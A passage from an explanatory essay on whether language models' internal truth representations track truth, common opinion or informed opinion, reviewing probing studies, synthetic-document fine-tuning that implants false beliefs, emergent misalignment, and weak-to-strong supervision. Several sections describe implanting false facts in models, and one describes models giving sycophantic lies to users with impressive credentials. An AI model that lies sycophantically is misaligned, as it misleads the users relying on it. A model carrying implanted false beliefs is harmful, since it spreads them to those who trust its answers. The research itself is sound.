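Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict *y′*. If it ignores *T*, its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of *ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|* and each of the others *(1 − ρ)/|A|*. If it knows *T*, it makes no error when *T* = 1 and has a loss of log|*A*| when *T* = 0, which averages *(1 − ρ)* log|*A*|. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two losses approaches the binary entropy of *ρ*:

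*H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)*

Knowing *T* therefore saves one bit per prediction if half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits if 80 percent are, and 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. The model can usually infer *T* from the first pair, because a random attribute is rarely the correct one.

### How one layer detects a false statement

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from earlier tokens and then *normalises* the result, which means rescaling it to a fixed length. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. Write *e* for the vector that represents a token as input, and *u* for the vector that makes the model more likely to output it. After training, the layer's main matrix *W* acts on a subject and an attribute approximately as follows, with positive coefficients:

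*W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)*

*W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y*

"The capital of France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts its own input vector. "Paris" subtracts that prediction and adds that input vector, so the contributions of this correct pair wholly or partly cancel. With "Rome" instead of "Paris", they don't cancel, and the squared length of their sum is greater by *2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂*. If all four coefficients equal 1, the sum has length 0 for a correct pair and 2 for an incorrect one.

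Normalisation converts this difference in length into a difference in confidence. After a correct pair, the vector contains little besides the prediction for the second subject, so rescaling the vector to a fixed length strengthens that prediction. After an incorrect pair, leftover terms take up much of that length and weaken the prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that correct and incorrect pairs are linearly separable only after normalisation.

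### Memorisation first, truth later

In experiments that trained the whole network, with 512 subjects and *ρ* = 0.99, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted them with near certainty even after a false pair. The linear truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at roughly the same time. The encoding took longer when errors were rarer, but it still emerged when only one example in a thousand was false. It never emerged in these networks when every example was true.

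Small transformers went through the same two phases on simple English sentences that the researchers had paired so that both were true or both false. Llama-3-8B is a more independent test because it learned from ordinary text. The model gave the correct ending of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. Moving its activations in the "true" direction tended to raise that probability again, so the direction affects what the model writes. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible way a truth encoding could arise and do not expect large models to use exactly the same one.

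### When the common answer is wrong

Ravfogel and colleagues say explicitly that an attribute in the artificial language is "true" only because it follows its subject most often in the training data. If compound C were toxic but nearly all the examples paired it with "safe", training would proceed in the same way, and the model would represent "toxic" as the false answer. Finding a truth direction is therefore not evidence that it tracks truth rather than common assertion.

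The artificial errors are also random, so they rarely agree with one another. Real errors often agree because people copy them.

Yet if errors cluster by author, a model could learn to favor the claims of a reliable minority. Suppose careful authors write a fifth of all texts, get 99 percent of everyday facts right and always reject a certain myth. Everyone else gets 80 percent right and always repeats the myth. Without evidence about the author, a model should assign the myth a probability of 0.8. After ten correct statements about everyday facts in a row, the odds that the author is careful rise from 1 to 4 to about 2 to 1, and the model should assign a probability of 0.68 to a rejection of the myth. A truth direction that developed from this pattern would track what careful authors believe and would be wrong only where they are.

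A truth direction could therefore follow any of three things, and different claims are needed to tell them apart.

| Claim | Truth | Common opinion | Informed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | True | True |
| People are either left-brained or right-brained | False | True | False |
| Stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers (opinions before the discovery of the bacterium) | False | True | True |

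Most probing studies use claims like the one about Paris, which cannot distinguish between truth, common opinion and informed opinion. Tests on popular misconceptions can show that a representation doesn't track common opinion, but only tests on mistakes that experts share, such as the one about ulcers, can distinguish truth from informed opinion.

### Unfamiliar and fictional statements

A truth direction might also classify a statement as false merely because it is unlike anything in the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and they labeled these neither true nor false.

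Probes trained only on the classes "true" and "false" often assigned invented statements to one of them with high confidence. A probe with a third class performed better, including on subjects it had not trained on. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, although they would be if truth lay on a single axis. Moving activations along this probe's "true" direction favoured correct endings over random ones, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the simplest probe.

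These models therefore distinguish a lack of information from a contradiction, which would be useful in a system that must output "unknown". But ignorance is easy to detect when the name is invented. Hundreds of forum posts discuss Compound C, but nobody has tested its toxicity, so a model could represent the claim as familiar without having good evidence for it.

Fiction offers a different comparison because many texts may repeat a fictional claim that nobody presents as fact. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" to the same three subjects. They relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true.

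| Subject | True statements lost after relabelling invented ones | True statements lost after relabelling fictional ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The models represent the fictional statements further from factual ones, so the fictional statements disturbed the probe less. Repetition alone does not make a model represent a claim as true, which counts against the simplest version of the view that models track what people say. But a false safety data sheet reads like a true one, without the many clues that usually mark fiction.

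The models' answers were less stable than the probe. When 100 invented statements preceded a question about a city, the models rejected 59 percent of the true statements they had accepted without that context. When 100 fictional statements preceded the question instead, they rejected 43 percent.

### More than one truth direction

Not every model has a consistent truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that consistency is closely related to the model's capability. Even in a model that has one, probes trained on different statements may find different directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and several kinds of lying. Probes often transferred poorly from one domain to another, but training on all the domains together recovered a direction that worked across them. Domain-specific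 directions influenced the model's output more than the general ones did.

The same research found that the later training that turns a model into an assistant moves its representations of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. A probe that works well on statements about geography may therefore miss a false reassurance about compound C given to the manufacturer's sales manager.

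### Beliefs that people used to hold

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used claims from the history of science that experts once believed and now reject to test whether a truth probe responds to what a particular group would assert. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general characters such as an Athenian chronicler. For each, they used a language model to write 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

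The falsehoods that people of the period believed had an average probe score of −1.10, slightly below the −0.97 of the falsehoods that people had always rejected. Statements that were true and accepted in both periods averaged +0.41. A probe that followed the beliefs of the period would score the believed falsehoods higher than the rejected ones.

A separate probe distinguished falsehoods that a historical person would have endorsed from other falsehoods with 95.2 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to represent what such a person would have endorsed separately from what is true, as a disentangled world model should. However, the believed falsehoods were largely outdated theories, while the others included made-up historical events, so the second probe may have partly detected the type of statement. Two random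 directions in such a large space would also be nearly perpendicular, so the angle shows only that the probes use different information.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models to play these characters, to see whether changing what a model asserts would change its truth representation. They measured the change on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

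| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the truth score of false claims | How often the model defended false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A more thorough method of instilling a character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that caused *emergent misalignment* | 0.28 | 56% |

After training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but its truth representation had hardly moved, so what it asserted clearly differed from what it represented as true. Emergent misalignment, a broad change for the worse that can follow narrow training, shifted the representation much further. In this case the training was on bad medical advice, and the shift was especially large for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, which are the source of the 0.28 figure. Training can therefore change a model's truth representation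 even when the facts stay the same.

The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief. The labels also limit what the experiment can show. The statements about the aether are labeled false because modern science rejects them, and modern authors who mention the aether usually say so. The experiment therefore separates truth from the opinions of Darwin's contemporaries but not from those of today's physicists, since a variable for present-day expert opinion would give the same scores as a variable for truth.

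### Popular misconceptions

Current misconceptions are a harder test in one respect, because many people still repeat them. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) examines claims from a book on 50 myths of popular psychology, such as that handwriting reveals personality and that lie detectors reliably expose dishonesty. The models' training data probably included both the myths and their refutations. As the title indicates, the models endorsed the myths less than people did, so they were not simply repeating popular opinion.

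They may still have been repeating informed opinion. Psychologists had debunked all these myths in print, so a model that gave more weight to careful authors would have learned the right answers from their work.

The wording of such tests can also reveal the answer. The correct reply to a question about a myth is often a denial, so a probe could score well by detecting denials. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) attempts to remove these surface clues from truthfulness benchmarks. One obstacle is that rewriting a false answer as a denial can easily make it true. For example, "Yes, the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" would become "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon," which is true.

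### Questions about belief and about sources

Disentanglement also requires that the truth of a claim not distort a model's account of what somebody believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 13,000 questions based on 500 true sentences and 500 false variants. Some of the questions were almost trivial. In one, a user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and then asks whether he or she believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim about arthritis is true.

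The models confirmed the user's belief 92.1 percent of the time when it was true, but only 54.4 percent when it was false. When someone else held the false belief, they answered correctly 80.7 percent of the time. So the models could often represent a false belief, but did not reliably report one that the user had just stated. Their training as assistants may have taught them to correct users instead of answering the question. The models are from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation, which is now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

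A world model that learns from assertions also has to judge who is making them. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses documents about invented institutions, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. Because the subjects do not exist, a model can get its answer only from the documents.

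In one task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model had instructions to ignore such sources and decline to answer if unsure. Every model failed more than 35 percent of the time, and most repeated the unreliable information in nearly every case. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, particularly the *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Results were worse on 413 pairs of real news articles, perhaps because the reliable and unreliable articles had similar styles.

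All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly, but they did not consistently use this information. Scientist AI would store the source of every communication act. These results suggest that storing sources would not by itself make a network weigh them correctly. However, the test used documents in a prompt, not in training data, and newer systems have since overtaken its best models, the 2025 reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

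### Training models on false facts

Researchers can also create a false consensus and test whether a model's truth representation follows it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they train a model on thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares this with other ways of implanting a claim, such as stating it in the prompt. Only the synthetic documents made models use the claim in later reasoning, defend it when challenged and represent it internally like genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge were harder to implant firmly.

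Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on documents that followed from these facts, placing each document after its own fact in the tags. Finally, they tested the model on false facts it had not seen in training.

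The main measure was how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The model backed down more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating activations from the middle of the network into the words they made more likely, then measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tags. In the newly trained model, they were no more prominent for a false fact than for a true one. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed the same pattern for that fact, but the words were still prominent for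 other false facts.

The measure detects only disbelief expressed in such words, and the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Even so, both the behaviour and the activations indicate that enough consistent assertion can move a claim from the false side of a model's representation to the true side.

This does not prove that the model confuses truth with assertion. The researchers had removed every reference to the correct facts from the documents, which seemed to be by many authors. A careful reader with no other information might have believed the documents too.

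## Which supervision would keep truth apart from assertion

Only outside evidence, such as a map, could have exposed the error in Sutradhar and Roger's documents about New York City. A world model that learns from human statements also needs outside evidence, which could come from measurements and proofs, paired records, information about who spoke and when, experiments on speakers, or sources whose accuracy somebody has checked.

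### Measurements, proofs and program outputs

Suppose a data set contains a manufacturer's sheet stating that compound C is safe, and a printout from an assay of the compound in which half the cells died, though a harmless dose should have left them alive. The printout is a partial label, as in the restricted labelling that Shu and colleagues studied. It fixes the truth latent for one claim, regardless of what anyone believes. Enough such printouts would be evidence against a model in which speakers never err.

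Measurements need careful wording, though. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose wind gauge jams and then always reads zero. The record "the gauge showed zero at noon" is still correct, but "there was no wind at noon" may be false. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization will occasionally produce such wrong observations, and suggest quality checks and more cautious predictions. It would be safer to record only the reading as a fact, treat the wind as a latent variable, and take the gauge's error rate from calibration tests. If the error rate came from what meteorologists write about such gauges, the measurement would depend on testimony again.

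Computer-checked proofs and program outputs require much less trust, but they concern mathematics and code, so a model cannot learn from them how often toxicologists are wrong.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the labelled claims resemble the others. Suppose laboratories test only disputed compounds, which make up a tenth of the total, and that authors are correct on 60 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest. A model that estimates authors' accuracy from the tested compounds will arrive at 60 percent, when their overall accuracy is 91.5 percent. If laboratories test whatever is cheapest to test, the model may overestimate authors' accuracy on difficult questions. Bengio and colleagues include variables for which statement entered the data at each step, so their framework can represent such choices, but the model would still have to learn how the laboratories chose.

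### Paired records

A journal publishes a paper in 2019 that calls compound C safe, then retracts the paper in 2023. The compound's chemistry is the same in both years, so the publication and the retraction form a pair in which the truth stays fixed while the published statement changes. This resembles the pairs of video frames that Locatello and colleagues used, in which some factors change and others stay the same. A model that had merged safety with the authors' opinion would have to represent the compound as less safe in 2023 than in 2019, which the pair rules out.

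But the compound's name and the manufacturer's original verdict also stayed the same, so a variable that tracked the verdict would fit the pair as well as one that tracked the truth. Locatello and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by requiring a set of pairs that have only one shared factor in common. Isolating truth would therefore take further pairs that share it but not the verdict, and whoever assembled them would usually have to know the truth already. Some pairs can be assembled without that knowledge because their claims are logically equivalent. "Compound C melts at 100 °C" and "compound C melts at 212 °F" are true or false together, even if rival firms make the two claims. But a coherent expert would also accept or reject both, so these pairs do not rule out a variable that tracks expert opinion.

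Pairs in which only the fact changes are harder to use. Suppose a supplier contaminates the April batch of compound C, and the manufacturer unknowingly ships it with the same data sheet as the pure March batch. Because the two data sheets are identical, they help a learner only if somebody has tested both batches.

Retractions can also mislead a model that treats the later record as the correct one. A journal may withdraw a sound paper because the manufacturer threatens to sue, or leave a bad one in print because nobody complains. Suppose 10 percent of papers are wrong, and journals retract 20 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the others. The probability that a retracted paper is wrong is then

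*(0.10 × 0.20)/(0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.53*

If journals followed opinion and retracted both kinds at the same rate, the probability would stay at 0.10. A model has to learn these rates from something other than retractions.

A disproof does not have this weakness. Suppose most specialists in a 2020 survey expect a conjecture to be true, and a computer-checked counterexample appears in 2026. Mathematical facts do not change, so the conjecture was already false in 2020. Together, the survey and the counterexample show a learner that informed opinion can be wrong, at least in mathematics.

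Pairs can also test a model without any labels. Shu and colleagues point out that pairs sharing a factor are enough to measure consistency. If *e(x)* is the value that the model infers for truth from record *x*, then

*E[(e(x) − e(x′))²]*

should be zero for pairs *x* and *x′* that share the truth. A variable that never changed would also pass, so the test needs a companion in which the truth does change. It also has to allow for evidence. A retraction is some evidence about compound C, so the model's probability that C is safe should fall even though the compound has not changed. An advertising campaign that contains no new information makes a better test, because that probability should then barely move.

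Ordinary language models handle corrections poorly. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, researchers trained models on documents that presented false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won a 100-metre race, and warned that they were false. The models still reasoned as if the claims were true. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the average rate of belief across six claims only to 39.9 percent. A data set full of retractions may therefore have little effect unless the training objective makes the model use them.

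### Source, venue and date

The sentence "compound C is safe" might appear in a manufacturer's brochure from 2015 and in a regulator's report from 2022. The source and date serve as the context variable in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that latent factors produce observations in the same way in every context, while the distribution of the factors varies. The theorem also requires the factors to be independent of each other within each context, but truth and belief are not independent.

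Describing the situation by truth and error instead can restore independence, but it leaves too many unknowns. Suppose authors in a journal assert 66 percent of the claims they consider, and users of a forum assert 58 percent. Both of these explanations fit:

| | Journal | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation 1:** share of claims that are true | 70% | 70% |
| Error rate | 10% | 30% |
| **Explanation 2:** share of claims that are true | 70% | 60% |
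| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

The forum's users may be less reliable, or they may discuss fewer true claims. Each new venue adds one frequency and two unknowns, so more venues do not help if each discusses different claims. They can help if at least three venues discuss the same claims and err independently.

Dates cause a similar problem because they can shift both latents at once. Suppose the manufacturer introduces a purer version of compound C in 2020 and advertises it heavily. Later records will show more confidence in a product that really is safer, and we cannot tell from the date alone how much of that confidence came from the advertising.

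Bengio and colleagues expect their system to use author, venue and date to weight sources by reliability. The report on false claims gives a reason to doubt this, since models kept the beliefs even when the documents supposedly came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. *Believe It or Not* cites earlier findings that when training data conflict, models favour claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. These models learned to reproduce the text itself, so the results do not directly test contextualization.

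### Changing what people say

An experimenter can change the assertion and leave the world alone. Suppose forty toxicologists read the same file on compound C, and a coin toss decides which side each one must argue. One record states that reviewer 12, assigned to defend the compound, wrote that it is safe. Another states that reviewer 13, assigned to oppose it, wrote that it is not. The coin cannot affect the compound's chemistry, so

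*P(safe | coin) = P(safe)*

In causal representation learning terms, this is a perfect intervention on assertion. Any variable that changes with the coin concerns the speakers, so the experiment is a good way to find the assertion latent. It reveals little about the truth latent. Reviewer 12's conclusion, for example, is no evidence about compound C, because the reviewer would have written the same thing about a poison. To learn how truth normally affects speech, the model also needs statements that the coin didn't assign, about claims that somebody has checked.

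The method assumes that the model has information about the assignment. Researchers who implant false claims in language models change what the documents say without disclosing the change. For each of 24 false claims, *Believe It or Not* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model used this claim when writing code for a smart oven or describing bakery safety procedures.

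Most of the beliefs persisted even when the prompt stated that the model had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

These experiments gave the models no evidence that the documents were invented. A better experiment would train two models on the same documents and tell only one that the writers were following instructions. If the models have separate latents, the documents should change the informed model's representation of the world much less than the other's. Explicit warnings failed, which suggests that models trained with ordinary fine-tuning would not pass this test.

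The result would need careful interpretation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that telling whether a model really believes an implanted claim is about as hard as telling whether it believes anything else, since the model may be playing a role or responding to the context. A test should therefore measure the model's actions and internal representations as well as its answers.

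### Sources of known reliability

Suppose a laboratory that has correctly classified 95 of 100 blind samples reports that compound C is toxic, while a trade magazine calls it safe. The laboratory's record fixes the link between its reports and the truth, so a model can use the laboratory as the instrument of known accuracy described earlier and work out how reliable the magazine is. Medical researchers do the equivalent in latent class models when they fix the accuracy of one test in advance.

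The estimated share of false claims depends heavily on the instrument's accuracy. In the earlier example, the instrument confirmed 90.9 percent of asserted claims, which implies that 4.5 percent of them are false if the instrument is 95 percent accurate. The estimate would be 1.3 percent at 92 percent accuracy and 7.4 percent at 98 percent. A hundred blind samples are too few to measure the accuracy precisely enough, because 95 correct answers are compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent.

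A source's accuracy must also come from comparing its claims with the world, such as with samples that a chemist prepared, because a good reputation is only more testimony. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on training AI systems for biological reasoning, traces methods for combining conflicting labels to Dawid and Skene (1979). Such methods overrate sources that share a mistake, so a model that treated the resulting accuracy estimates as known would repeat the error.

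### "Quirky" models and the move to harder questions

People most want a model's help with claims they cannot check, and those claims have no labels. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could check it until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope about one degree from the predicted position. Researchers can imitate this situation by withholding the answers to hard questions during training and using them only for testing.

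In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. For sums, they learned to accept an answer in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probing method averaged 0.79. This closed about 75 percent of the gap between a floor of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The method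 closed 89 percent of the gap when only the name changed and the questions were no harder.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. The same method closed 92 percent of the gap on review sentiment and 40 percent on science questions. On two other tasks, the floor and ceiling were too close for the measure to mean much.

Mallen and colleagues point out that Alice's labels are both the correct answers and the answers the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. When Bob's name appeared, probes on the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The choice of layer therefore acted as an inductive bias between two possibilities that fit the training labels equally well.

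CCS closed 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled hard questions.

The study is good evidence that a probe can find the right answer in a model that gives a wrong one. But the fine-tuning had given every model correct answers in Alice's contexts, which made it useful to represent them separately from Bob's. If every author in a field makes the same mistake, none of them supplies the correct answers, as Alice's contexts did.

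### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) makes claims harder while keeping their subject the same. Checking "The city of Paris is in France" takes one fact, while checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, takes five facts and a count. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while probes trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model therefore did represent the truth of many harder claims, but training probes on labels for easier claims did not find that representation.

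Similarly, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. In some early layers, probes trained on simple statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, but this error disappeared in the middle layers. Asking the model whether each statement was correct improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts but did not solve the problem with counting. All four models in the study were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the failures.

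Transfer can also work between very different tasks. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and used it to detect malicious computer commands. In Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99 percent of the unlabelled training commands were safe. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter model. This kind of probe was also among the methods that sorted fact-checked statements by political leaning. Combining the easy labels with CCS did not reliably help. Easy labels may therefore be enough only when truth is the most prominent difference between the claims.

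*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests cases in which a speaker has a reason to depart from the truth. Probes trained on any one of its five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changed its answer after a user with impressive qualifications stated a different one. Training as an assistant seems to be part of the cause, since probes trained on four of the truth types together reached 0.74 on these lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

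In another test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. The AUROC would be near 0 for a probe that followed only truth and near 1 for a probe that followed only the user's expectations. It was again about 0.55, which fits neither. Probes trained on this test scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance.

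The probe trained on all the domains together also worked on both kinds of lying. This suggests that, for a world model, a few labels from each field where speakers have reasons to mislead could help more than many additional labels for geography. The result does not show how to get labels in fields where nobody can check the claims.

Labellers can also be wrong. Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* studies this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. The strong model often outperforms its teacher. But *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most of this work assumes clean data, while real teachers and data often have systematic biases.

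*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the strong model often did worse than its weak teachers when the test data differed from the training data. The paper's method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. It gave more weight to the more accurate teachers and outperformed the alternatives by over 30 percent on shifted data. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly treats the problem as deciding which of a teacher's labels to trust, and warns that confident mistakes can do great damage after such a shift.

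Choosing among teachers helps only if they make different mistakes. None of these studies included the decisive test, which would use claims that experts got wrong until a later measurement corrected them. The tests below are proposals for a world model that learns from contextualized data.

| Supervision | What it fixes | What it leaves free | How to test the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, proofs and program outputs | The truth of the claims they settle | Claims of other kinds, and how reliable speakers are about them | Withhold all results from one field, then score the model on claims there that experts got wrong |
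| Paired records | That the truth stayed the same while a statement changed, or the reverse | Which of the unchanged properties is the truth | Add advertising that contains no evidence, then a real test result; only the result should noticeably change the truth estimate |
| Source, venue and date | Who made each statement, where and when | Whether venues differ in reliability or in how many of their claims are true | Compare the model's estimate of each source's reliability with measurements it has not seen |
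| Deliberate changes to what people say | Which variable responds to the speakers' instructions | How truth affects what people say without instructions | Train on the same documents with and without disclosing the instructions; disclosure should greatly reduce any change in the truth estimate |
| Sources of known reliability | The link between those sources' reports and the truth | Their accuracy on harder claims than the ones used to check them | Give the sources new blind samples of the harder kind, and compare their accuracy with the model's prediction |
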